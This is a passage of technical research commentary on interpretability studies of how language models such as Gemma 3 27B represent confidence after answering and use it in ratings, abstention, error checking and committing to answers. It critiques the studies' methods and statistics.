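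The 24.3% result shows that the state at the line break after the answer can support a higher rating even when the answer tokens do not. It does not measure how much that position contributes in normal use, because misleading information from the averaged answer tokens still pulled the rating down through every other route during the test. Kumaran and colleagues believe this position is the main route, but the result does not establish that. They also restored only high ratings, because low ones had little room to fall when the answer was corrupted.

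The researchers used ablation to test whether the model needs the state, averaging out the vector at a single position in 400 trials. Ablating the post-answer position disrupted the ratings, most strongly at layer 25. Ablating the next token had no effect, and ablating the rating position disrupted the ratings after layer 30.

The disruption was only partial, perhaps because the same information remains at other layers when it is removed from one, or because the model can produce a rating in other ways. Kumaran and colleagues also note that the average of high-confidence and low-confidence vectors does not represent medium confidence. The test can therefore show that the model uses the position, but not how high the rating would be without it.

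### Swapping vectors between questions

Restoring or removing the post-answer vector affects everything it carries, including information about the answer's content. To separate confidence from content, the researchers swapped vectors between high-confidence and low-confidence trials. As a control, they also swapped vectors between trials with similar confidence, which disturbs the content just as much. They matched the trials on question and answer length.

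At the post-answer position, swapping in vectors from low-confidence trials lowered the ratings of high-confidence answers, and swapping in vectors from high-confidence trials raised the ratings of low-confidence ones. Both effects exceeded those of the control swaps and peaked at layer 26. Swaps at the rating position produced the same pattern in later layers, but swaps at the next token did not. The post-answer position therefore carries something that affects confidence in the same way across unrelated questions, which a record of the answer's content could not do.

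The line break might hold only inputs to a rating, such as ease and familiarity, which tend to go with high confidence, and the model might combine them when it reads the request. The swap therefore does not show that the line break holds a finished evaluation.

### What the stored state contains

Probes help to distinguish a finished evaluation from the information used to make it. Kumaran and colleagues trained linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of activations, on 3,000 trials to predict the rating from each position and layer. At the post-answer position, a line break more than a hundred tokens before the rating, the probes accounted for up to about 75% of the variation in ratings on questions they were not trained on ($R^2$ ≈ 0.75). The information also appeared in earlier layers there than at the rating position. Because a weighted sum of the activations at the line break already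 comes close to the rating, little further calculation seems necessary, which favours a nearly finished evaluation.

But the probes could also predict the rating from activations at the next token and at the colon in the format instructions, where interventions had no effect. The probe results support the claim that confidence is stored at the post-answer position only because steering, patching, ablation and swaps also had effects there.

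To test whether the state is a first-order readout, the researchers compared it with six indices of the answer tokens' log-probabilities: the mean, minimum, maximum and variance, and the values for the first and last tokens. The reported $R^2$ values can look inconsistent because the regressions differ in what they predict and in the predictors they use.

| Predictor of the rating | Share of variance explained |
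|---|---|
| Mean log-probability, rating from the same run as the answer | 4.9% |
| Mean log-probability, rating from the second run | 8.4% |
| All six log-probability indices, second run | 10.0% |
| The model's rating in the first run, predicting the second | 40% |
| Activations before the answer, alone | about 20% |
| Post-answer activations, in addition to the six indices | 38.0% |
| Post-answer activations, alone | about 75% |

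In the main comparison, the six indices explain 10.0% and post-answer activations add 38.0% to a regression that already contains them, so the two together explain about 48%. Activations alone explain 75%, even though adding predictors should not remove information. The totals probably differ because the regressions used different penalties against overfitting. The researchers tuned the penalty for the 75% figure but fixed it at a low value for the comparison with log-probabilities. With thousands of activation values and only 3,000 trials, a low penalty lets a regression fit noise and predict new questions less well. If this explains the difference, 38.0% understates what the activations add.

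The log-probabilities came from the run in which Gemma wrote its answer, while the activations came from the run in which it gave the rating, which might favour the activations. This difference does not account for the log-probabilities' weak result, because they explained even less of the rating that Gemma gave in the same run as its answer (4.9%).

The results are good evidence that the rating is not a simple readout of these six indices. They are weaker evidence for a second-order evaluation, because the indices describe only the tokens that the model chose. If a model gives its answer a probability of 0.4, the remaining 0.6 could belong to a single rival or to dozens of unlikely alternatives. The indices would be the same in both cases, but the model would have better reason for confidence in the second. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) found that models trained to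 predict their own accuracy can do so by tracking how concentrated their beliefs are across the possible answers. A rating based on that concentration would still be first-order, because it would be a readout of the distribution that produced the answer, but the comparison with the six indices would not detect it.

Kumaran and colleagues describe the stored state as a richer evaluation of answer quality, but the resulting ratings separated right from wrong answers less well than mean log-probability did (AUROC 0.71 against 0.75). In later work on Gemma 4 31B, Kumaran found that the post-answer state predicts much better whether the model will stand by its answer than whether the answer is correct. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) also concludes that stated confidence depends on the answer a model has committed to but hardly on whether that answer is right.

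### The position that produces the answer

Kumaran and colleagues also tested the first-order account at the colon just before the answer, where the model produces the first answer token. If the confidence rating is a readout of the signals behind the answer, changing the activation vector at this colon should change the rating. Steering, patching and ablation there had no more effect than at the control position, although the same interventions did change the rating when applied at the line break on the same trials.

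This null result excludes only one version of the first-order account. When an answer has several tokens, the probabilities for all but the first come from positions within the answer, not from the colon. The rating prompt already contained the answer, so intervening at the colon could not change it. A model could still base its rating on how expected each token was if it calculated this at the answer tokens.

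The colon before the answer can hold more information about confidence when the question is multiple-choice. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a study with the same lead author, gave Gemma 3 27B such questions. Activations at the colon explained 39% of the variance in verbal confidence, about twice as much as in the trivia experiment, and log-probability confidence could not explain 27 of those 39 percentage points. Steering at this position also changed whether the model later abstained. At the colon, the model has already read all the options and can compare them, whereas on an open trivia question it has seen no candidate answer. The model may therefore start evaluating answers as soon as it has candidates, which can be before it answers.

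### The route from the answer to the rating

Kumaran and colleagues tested how the information reaches the rating by blocking attention connections and counting how often the first token of the rating changed. In the main prompt, more than a hundred tokens separate the line break from the rating position, and any of them could pass the information on. They therefore also used a very short prompt that asks for a digit from 0 to 9. With this prompt, they blocked the connection across 12 consecutive layers at a time.

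| Prompt | Blocked connection | Ratings changed |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Rating position to next token (control) | about 10% |
| Short | Rating position to question and answer | about 10% |
| Short | Rating position to post-answer position | about 21% |
| Short | Post-answer position to answer | about 20% |
| Long | Rating position to question and answer | about 10% |
| Long | Rating position to post-answer position | no effect |
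| Long | All later positions to post-answer position | 20% |
| Long | All later positions to last answer token | 50% |
| Long | The same, but post-answer position can still attend to it | 20% |
| Long | All later positions to all answer tokens | 70% |
| Long | The same, but post-answer position can still attend to them | 40% |

With the short prompt, information moved from the answer to the line break after it mainly at layers 22 to 28, and from the line break to the rating position at layers 30 to 36. Blocking the rating position from attending directly to the question and answer had no more effect than the control. This fits the stored account, in which information from the answer reaches the rating through the line break.

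The effect is modest, however. Blocking the connection to the post-answer position changed the first token of 21% of ratings, only about 11 percentage points more than the control. This metric also does not measure the size of the change, since a move from 8 to 7 counts as much as a move from 8 to 1.

With the long prompt, blocking the same direct connection had no effect. The researchers suggest that the information travelled through the tokens in between. Consistent with this, stopping all later positions from attending to the line break changed 20% of ratings. Stopping all later positions from reading the last answer token changed 50% of ratings, but only 20% when the line break could still read it. The line break after the answer can therefore carry much of the information from the answer to the rating.

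When the line break was the only link to the whole answer, 40% of ratings still changed, so later tokens normally get useful information from the answer without going through the line break. These tokens, which are part of the request for a rating, could evaluate the answer and pass the result to the final colon, which would not need to attend to the answer itself. Kumaran and colleagues show that the final colon does not compute the rating by attending directly to the question and answer, but this is narrower than their claim to have ruled out just-in-time computation. Stored confidence contributes to the rating, but with a long prompt, computation on request could also contribute.

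### Other prompts, datasets and models

Kumaran and colleagues repeated the steering, patching, ablation and swap experiments once with a prompt that asked for a number from 0 to 100, and once in Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model with 28 layers. In both cases, the post-answer position affected the ratings more than the next token did, and its effects appeared earlier than those at the rating position. Steering was weaker in Qwen, which rarely used the extreme confidence classes. The researchers therefore had to build its confidence direction from answers rated "Likely" and "Unlikely", which gave a smaller contrast.

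Gemma 3 27B also showed effects at the post-answer position on MMLU and on maths problems, of which it solved 40.2%. The swaps were less convincing on MMLU, where giving a low-confidence answer a high-confidence vector produced only a non-significant trend towards higher ratings. Gemma gave mostly high ratings on MMLU, so there were few low-confidence cases to test.

The researchers also tested Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters and 40 layers, using prompts that contained its written reasoning as well as its answer. Restoring the post-answer vector recovered a substantial part of the confidence that Magistral lost when they corrupted the question, reasoning and answer. Swaps also shifted its ratings, mainly upwards, because about 92% of them were already "Almost certain". Magistral's result differed in one important test, where averaging out the post-answer vector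 had no more effect than averaging out the vector at the next token.

The post-answer state can therefore raise Magistral's confidence, but the model does not need it. In probes, information about the rating increased along the written reasoning and peaked at its last token, where it was about as strong as at the post-answer position. The model may be able to use the information at the end of its reasoning, which would explain why removing the copy at the line break has little effect. An intervention that removed the information from both positions at once would test this explanation.

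These replications cover different tasks and models but vary the wording little. Kumaran and colleagues did not paraphrase their prompts or instruct the models to answer confidently or uncertainly. Such instructions might change the stored state, or only how the model turns that state into a rating.

### Related evidence and criticism from other groups

All six researchers work for Google DeepMind, which develops Gemma, and no other group appears to have repeated their interventions, though several studies from elsewhere are relevant to parts of the account.

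*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared probes trained on activations from before and after a model solved a problem. Probes on the later activations were better calibrated through most of the network, and both sets of probes did better than verbal confidence. This is consistent with the model's evaluation developing as it answers. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models of 3 to 9 billion parameters that gave near-maximum confidence in over 90% of cases, whether or not they were right. Probes on the same questions reached AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8, so some models' stated confidence omits information that their activations contain.

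A probe for correctness may mostly be detecting hard questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested this early in a model's reasoning. After it controlled for question difficulty, hidden states added little to the probe's ability to rank answers to different questions, though they could still help separate a right from a wrong answer to the same question. Difficulty alone probably does not explain the post-answer state in Gemma, because activations taken after the model read the question but before it answered predicted the trivia ratings much less well. Comparing several answers to each question would be a more direct test.

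Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, steered stated confidence in three other models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They asked each model how confident it was that it could answer a question, but did not have it answer. On maths problems, steering moved Llama 3.1 8B's average confidence from 45% down to 18% or up to 86%. So a model can form a steerable confidence signal without an answer to evaluate. Some of what Gemma stores after its answer may be a similar judgement about the question, carried forward. The experiment does not help determine when Gemma forms its rating, because Miao and Ungar took their activations after the request for confidence.

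Miao and Ungar also report that the directions for accuracy and for stated confidence are almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. They infer that a model has information about when it is likely to be wrong but doesn't reflect it in its stated confidence. However, the similarity depends on the method. When they calculated the directions by subtracting group averages instead of fitting regressions, it was 0.26 for prompts that asked only for confidence and −0.63 when the model solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same response. The near-zero figure also compares probes trained under two different prompts, so the difference in prompts may have contributed to it.

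The claim that the stored state is second-order faces a more general objection. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two conditions for showing that a model monitors its own states. The model's report must depend on information that can't be worked out from the input alone, and the report must come from a representation about the model's other representations. They found that existing tests often fail the first condition. In one test, Gemma 3 27B correctly predicted 48% of the labels that researchers had derived from its internal states, while a simple classifier that saw only the embeddings of two names from the material reached 57%.

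Meeting the first condition would not be enough. Singh and colleagues compare such tests with sentiment analysis, in which a model uses its hidden states to judge whether a text is positive without examining the states themselves. Gemma could produce its rating the same way, by judging how well the answer fits the question, as it might for an answer written by anyone. This would be a separate evaluation as Kumaran and colleagues use the term, but they leave open whether it amounts to introspection in a stronger sense.

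A related control would give the questions and Gemma's answers to another model of similar ability and test how well that model's activations predict Gemma's ratings. If they predicted the ratings as well as Gemma's own activations, the post-answer state might only be a judgement about the text. If Gemma's activations did clearly better, they would contain information that the text does not provide, although that information could still be first-order.

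## How internal confidence affects abstaining, committing and error checking

A model might use internal information about its confidence only to state a rating. If that information also guides other behaviour, changing it should change decisions such as whether to answer a question, accept its own answer on a second look, or show that answer to a user. Three studies from 2026, all led by Dharshan Kumaran of Google DeepMind, examine these decisions. To interpret them, we have to separate the confidence signal from the threshold the model applies to it.

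### Signal and threshold

A model may often decline to answer because it doubts its answers (a low confidence signal) or because it requires near certainty before giving one (a high threshold). Similarly, a model may stubbornly keep an answer because it has become more confident in it or because it now needs a stronger reason to switch.

Signal-detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, estimates the two separately. When a model checks answers, the hit rate $H$ is the share of correct answers it accepts, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Then:

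$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity, $d'$, measures how well the signal separates correct answers from wrong ones. The criterion, $c$, reflects the threshold. It is negative if the model is biased toward accepting answers and positive if it is biased against accepting them.

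Two models with similar accuracy can make opposite errors. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether a model knows when to call an external tool. Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini had nearly the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, but Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it in most cases, including many where it should not have.

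To compare thresholds across models, Dong and colleagues wrote questions in which a fixed rule determines how much an action would help. For example, a humidifier helps in a very dry room but does harm in a dangerously humid one. Across 44 open models, sensitivity rose with size within a model family, but size did not determine the threshold. Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B, both the same size, had thresholds on opposite sides of the ideal one.

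Steering could move the criterion. On the tool-calling test, it raised one Mistral model's call rate from 37% to 55% and lowered its criterion from 0.39 to −0.13, but phi-4's call rate rose only from 57% to 59%. Training four models to imitate their own steered copies also shifted the criterion, without a significant change in sensitivity.

These results show that researchers can change how readily a model acts without changing how well it tells good actions from bad ones. They do not measure internal confidence, because the evidence score comes from a rule outside the model. The criterion also reflects any preference for a particular word. In four of the 16 models that Dong and colleagues tested with reversed questions, a preference for answering "No" explained most of the apparent caution.

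Researchers cannot always tell from behaviour alone whether an intervention changed a model's confidence or its threshold for abstaining. Suppose a model abstains when its confidence $C$ is below a threshold $T$, and steering adds $\delta$ to its confidence on every question. The model now abstains when $C + \delta < T$, or equivalently when $C < T - \delta$. Raising every confidence by 0.10 therefore has the same effect on abstention as lowering the threshold from 0.60 to 0.50. To tell the two apart, researchers have to measure confidence in a task that does not depend on the threshold.

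### Choosing whether to answer

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, tests abstention in four phases. The main experiments used 1,000 factual questions with four options each.

| Phase | Task | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choose one of the four options | Measure confidence before abstaining is possible |
| 2 | Same questions, with a fifth option to abstain | Test whether Phase 1 confidence predicts abstention |
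| 3 | Phase 2 task while researchers steer Gemma 3 27B | Test whether an internal signal causes abstention |
| 4 | Abstain if confidence is below a stated level, from 0% to 100% | Vary the threshold |

The Phase 2 prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was better to be safe than sorry, although every question had a correct option.

GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly in Phase 1. In Phase 2 it abstained on 56.6% and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly. A rise of 10 percentage points in its Phase 1 log-probability confidence cut the probability of abstaining by about 12 points. Confidence predicted abstention better than the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia, with a standardised effect about ten times that of any of these alternatives.

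Even so, confidence left most of the variation in abstention unexplained, with a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.106. Accuracy also rose only slightly. GPT-4o abstained on more than half of the questions but still got nearly a third of the rest wrong.

The researchers estimated an implicit threshold of about 77% for GPT-4o, the confidence at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain. By their estimates, its chance of abstaining fell gradually as its confidence rose, from about 73% at 57% confidence to about 27% at 97% confidence. Gemma 3 27B had a much lower threshold of about 38%, and it abstained on 27.2% of the questions.

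The figure of 77% is uncertain, because the study's supplement gives a different result. Its regression with confidence as the only predictor is:

$$P(\text{abstain}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-(2.746 - 4.871\,C)\right)}$$

This equals one half when $C$ is 2.746/4.871, or 0.56. The reported threshold comes from a regression that also includes question difficulty, but difficulty barely improved the fit, so including it should not have moved the threshold by 21 points. The finding that GPT-4o abstains more when it is less confident does not depend on which figure is right.

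Verbal confidence also helped predict abstention in all four models analysed, even after controlling for log-probability confidence. The two measures correlated only moderately, at about 0.3 to 0.4. A model's decision to abstain therefore seems to depend on more than the probability of its chosen option.

Phase 4 changed the threshold directly. The stated level at which GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain was approximately:

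$$T_{50} = 1.80\,C - 97.6$$

$T_{50}$, the stated threshold at which a model abstains half the time, and the model's confidence $C$ are both percentages. They would be equal in a model that was perfectly calibrated and followed the stated threshold perfectly. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o's $T_{50}$ was 46%, so it abstained half the time even when told to answer if it was more than 46% sure. The stated threshold and the model's confidence had effects of similar size, as we would expect if the model compares the two.

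The same instruction had little effect on Gemma 3 27B. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of it and used the one that made Gemma abstain every time when the stated threshold was 100%. Gemma can follow a threshold under that wording, but the experiment doesn't show that it does so reliably.

The researchers conclude that instructions change the threshold and leave the underlying confidence mostly intact, because Phase 1 confidence still predicted behaviour in Phase 4. This is weak evidence, because Phase 1 was a separate run with no threshold in the prompt. The instruction could have changed the model's confidence in Phase 4 without affecting the confidence measured in Phase 1.

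### Steering abstention

In Phase 3, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B at the last token of the prompt, just before it chose an option. They built the steering direction from questions that Gemma had answered correctly when it could have abstained. For each question, they subtracted the probability of abstaining from the probability of the best answer, both after temperature scaling, to get a margin. To get the direction, they subtracted the average activations for 25 low-margin questions from the average for 25 high-margin ones.

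Steering greatly changed how often Gemma abstained on 500 other questions. Without it, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of them. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, the abstention rate rose to 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence and fell to 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. The added vectors were at most 6% of the size of the residual stream.

Accuracy on the questions that Gemma answered changed much less, from 59.2% when steering made it answer only a third of all questions to 53.7% when it answered 93%. Steering therefore mainly changed how many questions Gemma answered, and had less effect on how well it chose which ones to answer. Either a general shift in confidence or a change in the threshold for answering would produce this result.

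To separate these explanations, the researchers used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of steering's effect on abstention passed through each of two intermediate quantities. The first was the shift in confidence from the abstention option to the best answer. The second was the change in the decision rule, meaning how often Gemma abstained at a given level of confidence in its best answer. For each quantity, the researchers multiplied steering's effect on that quantity by the quantity's effect on abstention.

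| Route | Effect on log-odds of abstaining | Share of total effect |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in confidence | −0.55 | 67.1% |
| Change in decision rule | −0.22 | 26.2% |
| Neither of these | −0.32 | not reported |
| Total | −0.82 | 100% |

The three effects add up to −1.09, not −0.82, so the shares cannot be read as parts of a whole. The third effect alone equals 39% of the total. The researchers note that effects need not add up exactly when a logistic curve links them to the outcome.

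A more serious problem is that the analysis is circular. In this experiment Gemma always chose the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the abstention option was more probable than every answer, which is when the margin was negative. The first mediator is the change in this margin. The analysis therefore shows that steering changed abstention by changing the quantity that determines it, which would be true whatever steering did inside the model.

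For example, Gemma's average confidence without steering was 0.37 in its best answer and 0.25 in abstaining, a margin of 0.12. If steering lowered Gemma's internal estimate that its answer was correct, confidence in that answer would fall and the margin could become negative. If steering instead raised the threshold for answering and left that estimate unchanged, confidence in abstaining would rise. The answers would also lose probability, because the probabilities of the five options sum to one. The analysis would attribute both cases largely to confidence, although the second is a change of threshold.

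The study's Phase 4 results support this objection. When the researchers measured GPT-4o's confidence with the abstention option available, it correlated with abstention at −0.91, and the stated threshold had little further influence. They concluded that this confidence already included the threshold's effect. The mediation analysis also uses confidence measured while abstention is available.

The steering direction has the same weakness, because its high-margin and low-margin groups differed both in confidence in the best answer (0.64 against 0.29) and in confidence in abstaining (0.12 against 0.27). The direction could represent confidence, a general readiness to answer, or both. The steering result is still strong evidence that an internal state just before the answer can control abstention, but we cannot tell from the 67.1% figure how much of that control is due to confidence.

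A better test would build the direction in Phase 1, where the model cannot abstain, and apply it in Phase 2. It would also check whether steering with this direction changes the model's estimate of its accuracy in a task with no option to abstain.

### Checking its own answers

Signal and threshold are easier to separate in error checking, because each answer is right or wrong and the model judges which. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions and rate its confidence. In a new prompt, they showed it the question and its answer, labelled "Your answer", and asked whether the answer was correct. Finally, they asked what it believed the correct answer was.

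Gemma accepted 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Its sensitivity was 1.67, so it had useful information about its errors, but its criterion was −1.34, which means it accepted answers very readily.

Some of this leniency is justified, because about three quarters of Gemma's answers were correct. If the signal follows the normal distributions that the formulas assume, a threshold chosen to minimise wrong verdicts would still accept about 44% of the wrong answers. Gemma's verdicts were wrong for about 18% of all answers, and that threshold would reduce this to about 16%. Moving the threshold would expose many more errors but also reject more correct answers.

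The researchers also tested answers that Gemma had not generated, using 1,929 of the questions and changing the label "Your answer" to "The candidate's answer". Gemma accepted 31% of plausible wrong answers, 11% of wrong answers on a related topic, and 2% of answers from an unrelated field. It accepted 59% of its own wrong answers when they appeared under the same label.

Gemma therefore accepted its own errors more often than invented ones, even when the prompt did not identify the answers as Gemma's. This differs from choice-supportive bias, which depends on the prompt showing the model that it gave the answer. A simpler explanation is that Gemma had answered most of the questions with invented errors correctly, so it could usually produce the right answer to them, whereas its own errors were on questions it had already failed to answer correctly.

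The label may still have some effect, since Gemma accepted 68% of its errors when the prompt called them its own. But that figure comes from a larger set of questions, so the difference may not be due to the label. Researchers could test this by showing Gemma the same wrong answers to the same questions under both labels. They could also test invented answers only on questions Gemma got wrong, to see whether it is still stricter with them than with its own answers.

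### What the model knows about its errors

Activations at the post-answer position, which earlier experiments had linked to confidence ratings, also predicted whether Gemma would accept or reject an answer. A probe at this position in layer 30 did so with an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.908 for the best combination of output measures, which included whether the answer was correct. Among wrong answers alone, the probe reached 0.958 and the output measures 0.715, although a figure caption in the same study gives 0.892 for the probe.

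The position comes before the request to check the answer, so a judgement close to the verdict must already be present when the request arrives. Across all questions, the probe's score correlated more strongly with the strength of Gemma's later verdict (0.91) than with its verbal confidence (0.60) or whether the answer was correct (0.46).

Kumaran and colleagues interpret this as second-order confidence, meaning a partly separate evaluation of the answer. They argue that a first-order system could not detect its own errors, because it gives the answer to which it assigns the highest probability and so would have no basis for rejecting it. This argument holds when there are only two options, but the most likely answer to an open trivia question might have a probability of only 30%. A first-order system could then give that answer and correctly judge that it is probably wrong.

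The stronger evidence comes from Gemma's wrong answers. An answer's log-probability did not help predict whether Gemma would reject it (AUROC 0.48), but verbal confidence did (0.74). As with the confidence ratings, this rules out a simple readout of the answer's average log-probability as the explanation, but not a readout of how the remaining probability was spread across rival answers.

The researchers used activation patching to test whether the post-answer state can produce the verdict. In a sample of 1,000 questions, they replaced the answer tokens with averages, which reduced sensitivity from 1.17 to 0.09. They then restored the original vector at one position and layer at a time.

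| Position restored | Peak layer | Share of lost sensitivity recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Last answer token | 15 | about 100% |
| Post-answer position | 30 | about 74% |
| Token after that | none | none |
| Last token of the prompt | 35 | about 107% |

Restoring the post-answer vector recovered much of Gemma's sensitivity, meaning its ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones. This result is evidence about the signal itself, because a vector that only made Gemma more willing to say "yes" would have raised its acceptance of correct and wrong answers alike.

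Ablating the post-answer position by replacing its vector with an average had almost no effect on sensitivity at any layer, so that position is not necessary. Ablating the last answer token in the same way reduced sensitivity to −0.21 at layer 22 but had no effect by layer 30. At layer 27, ablating the last answer token alone left sensitivity at 0.82, and ablating both positions left it at 0.31.

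The last answer token and the post-answer position therefore appear to carry some of the same information, and the model can use the copy at the last answer token when the post-answer one is missing. Ablating the last answer token also removes part of the answer that Gemma has to check. In Qwen 2.5 7B, too, the post-answer state was enough to restore error detection but not necessary for it.

### Correcting the errors

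Gemma's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2% when it gave a second answer. Resampling could not explain this gain, because Gemma chose the most likely token each time. The second answers were often long, so GPT-4o judged whether they were correct. Its judgements agreed with exact text matching for 93.2% of first answers but only 83.8% of second answers. Some disagreement is natural with longer answers, but scoring may still have affected the 3.7-point gain.

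Gemma's verdict on a wrong answer strongly predicted whether it would change that answer. When finally asked for the correct answer, Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of those it had just accepted. The accepted answers made up 328 of the 856 it changed.

The verdict did not predict whether the revision would succeed. About a third of the changed answers were correct, whether or not Gemma had spotted the error. Verbal confidence didn't predict success either, and all the output measures combined had an AUROC of 0.475, slightly worse than chance.

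A probe at the post-answer position reached 0.614. On the same task in Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe reached 0.679 and the output measures reached 0.575. The post-answer state therefore contains some information about whether the model can fix an error, but not enough for a developer to rely on.

The probe did much better on the invented answers, with AUROCs from 0.81 to 0.86. But Gemma had originally answered most of those questions correctly, so the probe may mainly have detected whether Gemma could answer correctly. The probe also scored 0.862 on a task that tested whether Gemma could tell if one sentence follows from another. A probe trained on trivia performed near chance on that task, and vice versa, so Gemma does not seem to have one general signal for errors it can correct.

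### Committing to an answer

The correlations from error checking suggested that the post-answer state follows the model's later verdict on its answer more closely than it follows whether the answer is correct. Kumaran tested this directly in June 2026. Each model answered a question and, in a separate run, rated its confidence. In a third run, it saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or say "I don't know". The prompts for the first two runs did not mention this choice.

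For each measure of confidence, Kumaran computed two AUROCs on the same questions. One measured how well confidence predicted whether the model would withhold its answer, and the other how well it predicted whether the answer was correct. Kumaran subtracted the second from the first and called the result the decision–truth gap.

With four models on two datasets, the median gap was 0.13 for confidence stated in words and 0.02 for log-probability. Four models that reason before answering showed a similar pattern on four datasets, with a median gap of 0.16 for verbal confidence and a positive gap in 15 of the 16 model-dataset combinations. A high rating therefore predicted whether the model would stand by its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

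A model's confidence ratings can predict its decisions better than they predict correctness, even if they are genuine estimates of correctness. If a model withholds every answer it rates below 60%, its ratings predict its decisions perfectly but predict correctness only as well as its knowledge allows. Kumaran acknowledges this and therefore removed the part of each rating that log-probability could explain. In the four models that do not reason first, the remainder still predicted whether the model withheld its answer (median AUROC 0.64) but did not predict correctness (0.49).

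Kumaran concludes that verbal confidence contains a component specific to commitment. Kumaran argues that if the rating were just a noisy estimate of correctness, the rest of the rating would be noise and would predict neither outcome. But this does not follow if the model bases its decision on the same noisy estimate, because the noise then affects the decision too.

This effect can be large. Suppose evidence and random error, both normally distributed, contribute equally to the model's estimate, and the model withholds the half of its answers with the lowest estimates. The error alone then predicts, with an AUROC of 0.83, which answers the model withholds, but it predicts correctness only at chance. The observed pattern therefore does not require a separate commitment component. For instance, a model might commit to answers on familiar topics because it overestimates its accuracy on them.

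Kumaran also trained probes on Gemma 4 31B. The table compares them with a prediction that combined log-probability and two forms of verbal confidence.

| Predictor | AUROC for withholding the answer | AUROC for correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability and verbal confidence | about 0.82 | about 0.66 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Probe at the post-answer position | 0.94 | 0.66 |

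The probe read the post-answer state before Gemma was told it could withhold the answer. Most of the information about Gemma's later decision appeared only after it answered, so that information reflected more than a judgement about the question. This agrees with the error-checking study, which examined a different decision.

The gap between 0.94 and 0.66 is weaker evidence about what the state represents. Even a state that encoded only Gemma's best estimate of correctness would predict Gemma's decision better than it predicted actual correctness, because Gemma's activations produce the decision, while correctness also depends on facts they may not encode.

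The two probes' directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of −0.01. This could mean that Gemma represents commitment and correctness separately, but unrelated directions are nearly always close to right angles in a space with thousands of dimensions. Noise in the probes also pushes the similarity towards zero. A researcher could check how much the value means by training each probe separately on two halves of the data and comparing the two versions of that probe.

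### Steering the decision to commit

Kumaran then tested whether a direction tied to verbal confidence could change Gemma 4's decision about whether to withhold its answer. To find the direction, Kumaran compared activations for answers that had received high and low confidence ratings, then removed any overlap with the corresponding direction for log-probability. The activations came from just after the answer, before any mention of withholding it, which avoids the circularity in the abstention study.

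Steering towards low verbal confidence made Gemma withhold more answers. Steering towards high verbal confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma already withheld few answers. Steering along the direction specific to log-probability also changed the decision, so both kinds of confidence can influence whether Gemma commits to an answer.

The added vectors were 12% of the size of the residual stream, twice the maximum in the abstention study. Kumaran also took the direction from a different position than the one where it was applied, which was the last token of the later prompt, where Gemma makes its choice. The experiment shows that the direction can influence the decision, but not that the state just after the answer normally influences it. Steering or patching the position just after the answer, inside the later prompt, would test whether it does.

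In Gemma 3 27B, the directions for verbal and log-probability confidence were too similar to separate in this way. Their cosine similarity was about 0.80 in the most relevant layer. In Gemma 4, it was between 0.35 and 0.48. The two kinds of confidence may therefore be more distinct in some models than in others.

### Evaluation or readiness to commit

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues described the post-answer state as an evaluation of answer quality, while the June 2026 study describes it as readiness to commit. These descriptions are compatible if the state holds the model's estimate of how good its answer is, including any errors in that estimate, and the model later uses the estimate to decide what to do. The state would then predict the model's ratings, verdicts and commitments better than it predicts whether the answer is correct.

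Other evidence suggests that the model applies the final threshold later. Kumaran repeated the experiment without the warning that it was better to be safe than sorry. On one dataset, GPT-4o withheld 72.2% of its answers with the warning and 34.6% without it. The warning came after the answer, so the causal mask would prevent it from affecting a post-answer state. If the same state can lead to either decision, it cannot contain the complete decision.

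In Gemma 4, the post-answer states formed two clusters, as if the model had already sorted its answers into ones to show and ones to withhold. The smaller cluster held 15.7% of the answers, and Gemma 4 withheld 15.3% under the cautious prompt. This match favours the commitment account. But the models together withheld fewer answers without the warning, and if Gemma 4 did too, the smaller cluster's share would no longer match the share withheld. The clusters might instead separate answers the model represents as right from those it represents as wrong.

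One experiment could distinguish between the accounts by changing the threshold before the model answers. The researcher would begin the prompt by saying that wrong answers carry either a small or a large penalty, then insert the same question and answer in both versions. Activations at the post-answer position could then reflect the penalty. Because the penalty is not evidence about the answer, it should affect readiness to commit but not an evaluation of the answer.

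The researcher would compare the post-answer states under the two penalties, then patch the state from the large-penalty run into the small-penalty run. The model would then either rate the probability that its answer is correct or decide whether to show it.

| Measurement | If the state is an evaluation | If the state is readiness to commit |
|---|---|---|
| Post-answer state under a large penalty | Same estimate of correctness | Shift towards withholding |
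| Decision after the patch | Little change | More answers withheld |
| Confidence rating after the patch | Little change | Lower, if the rating reads the same state |

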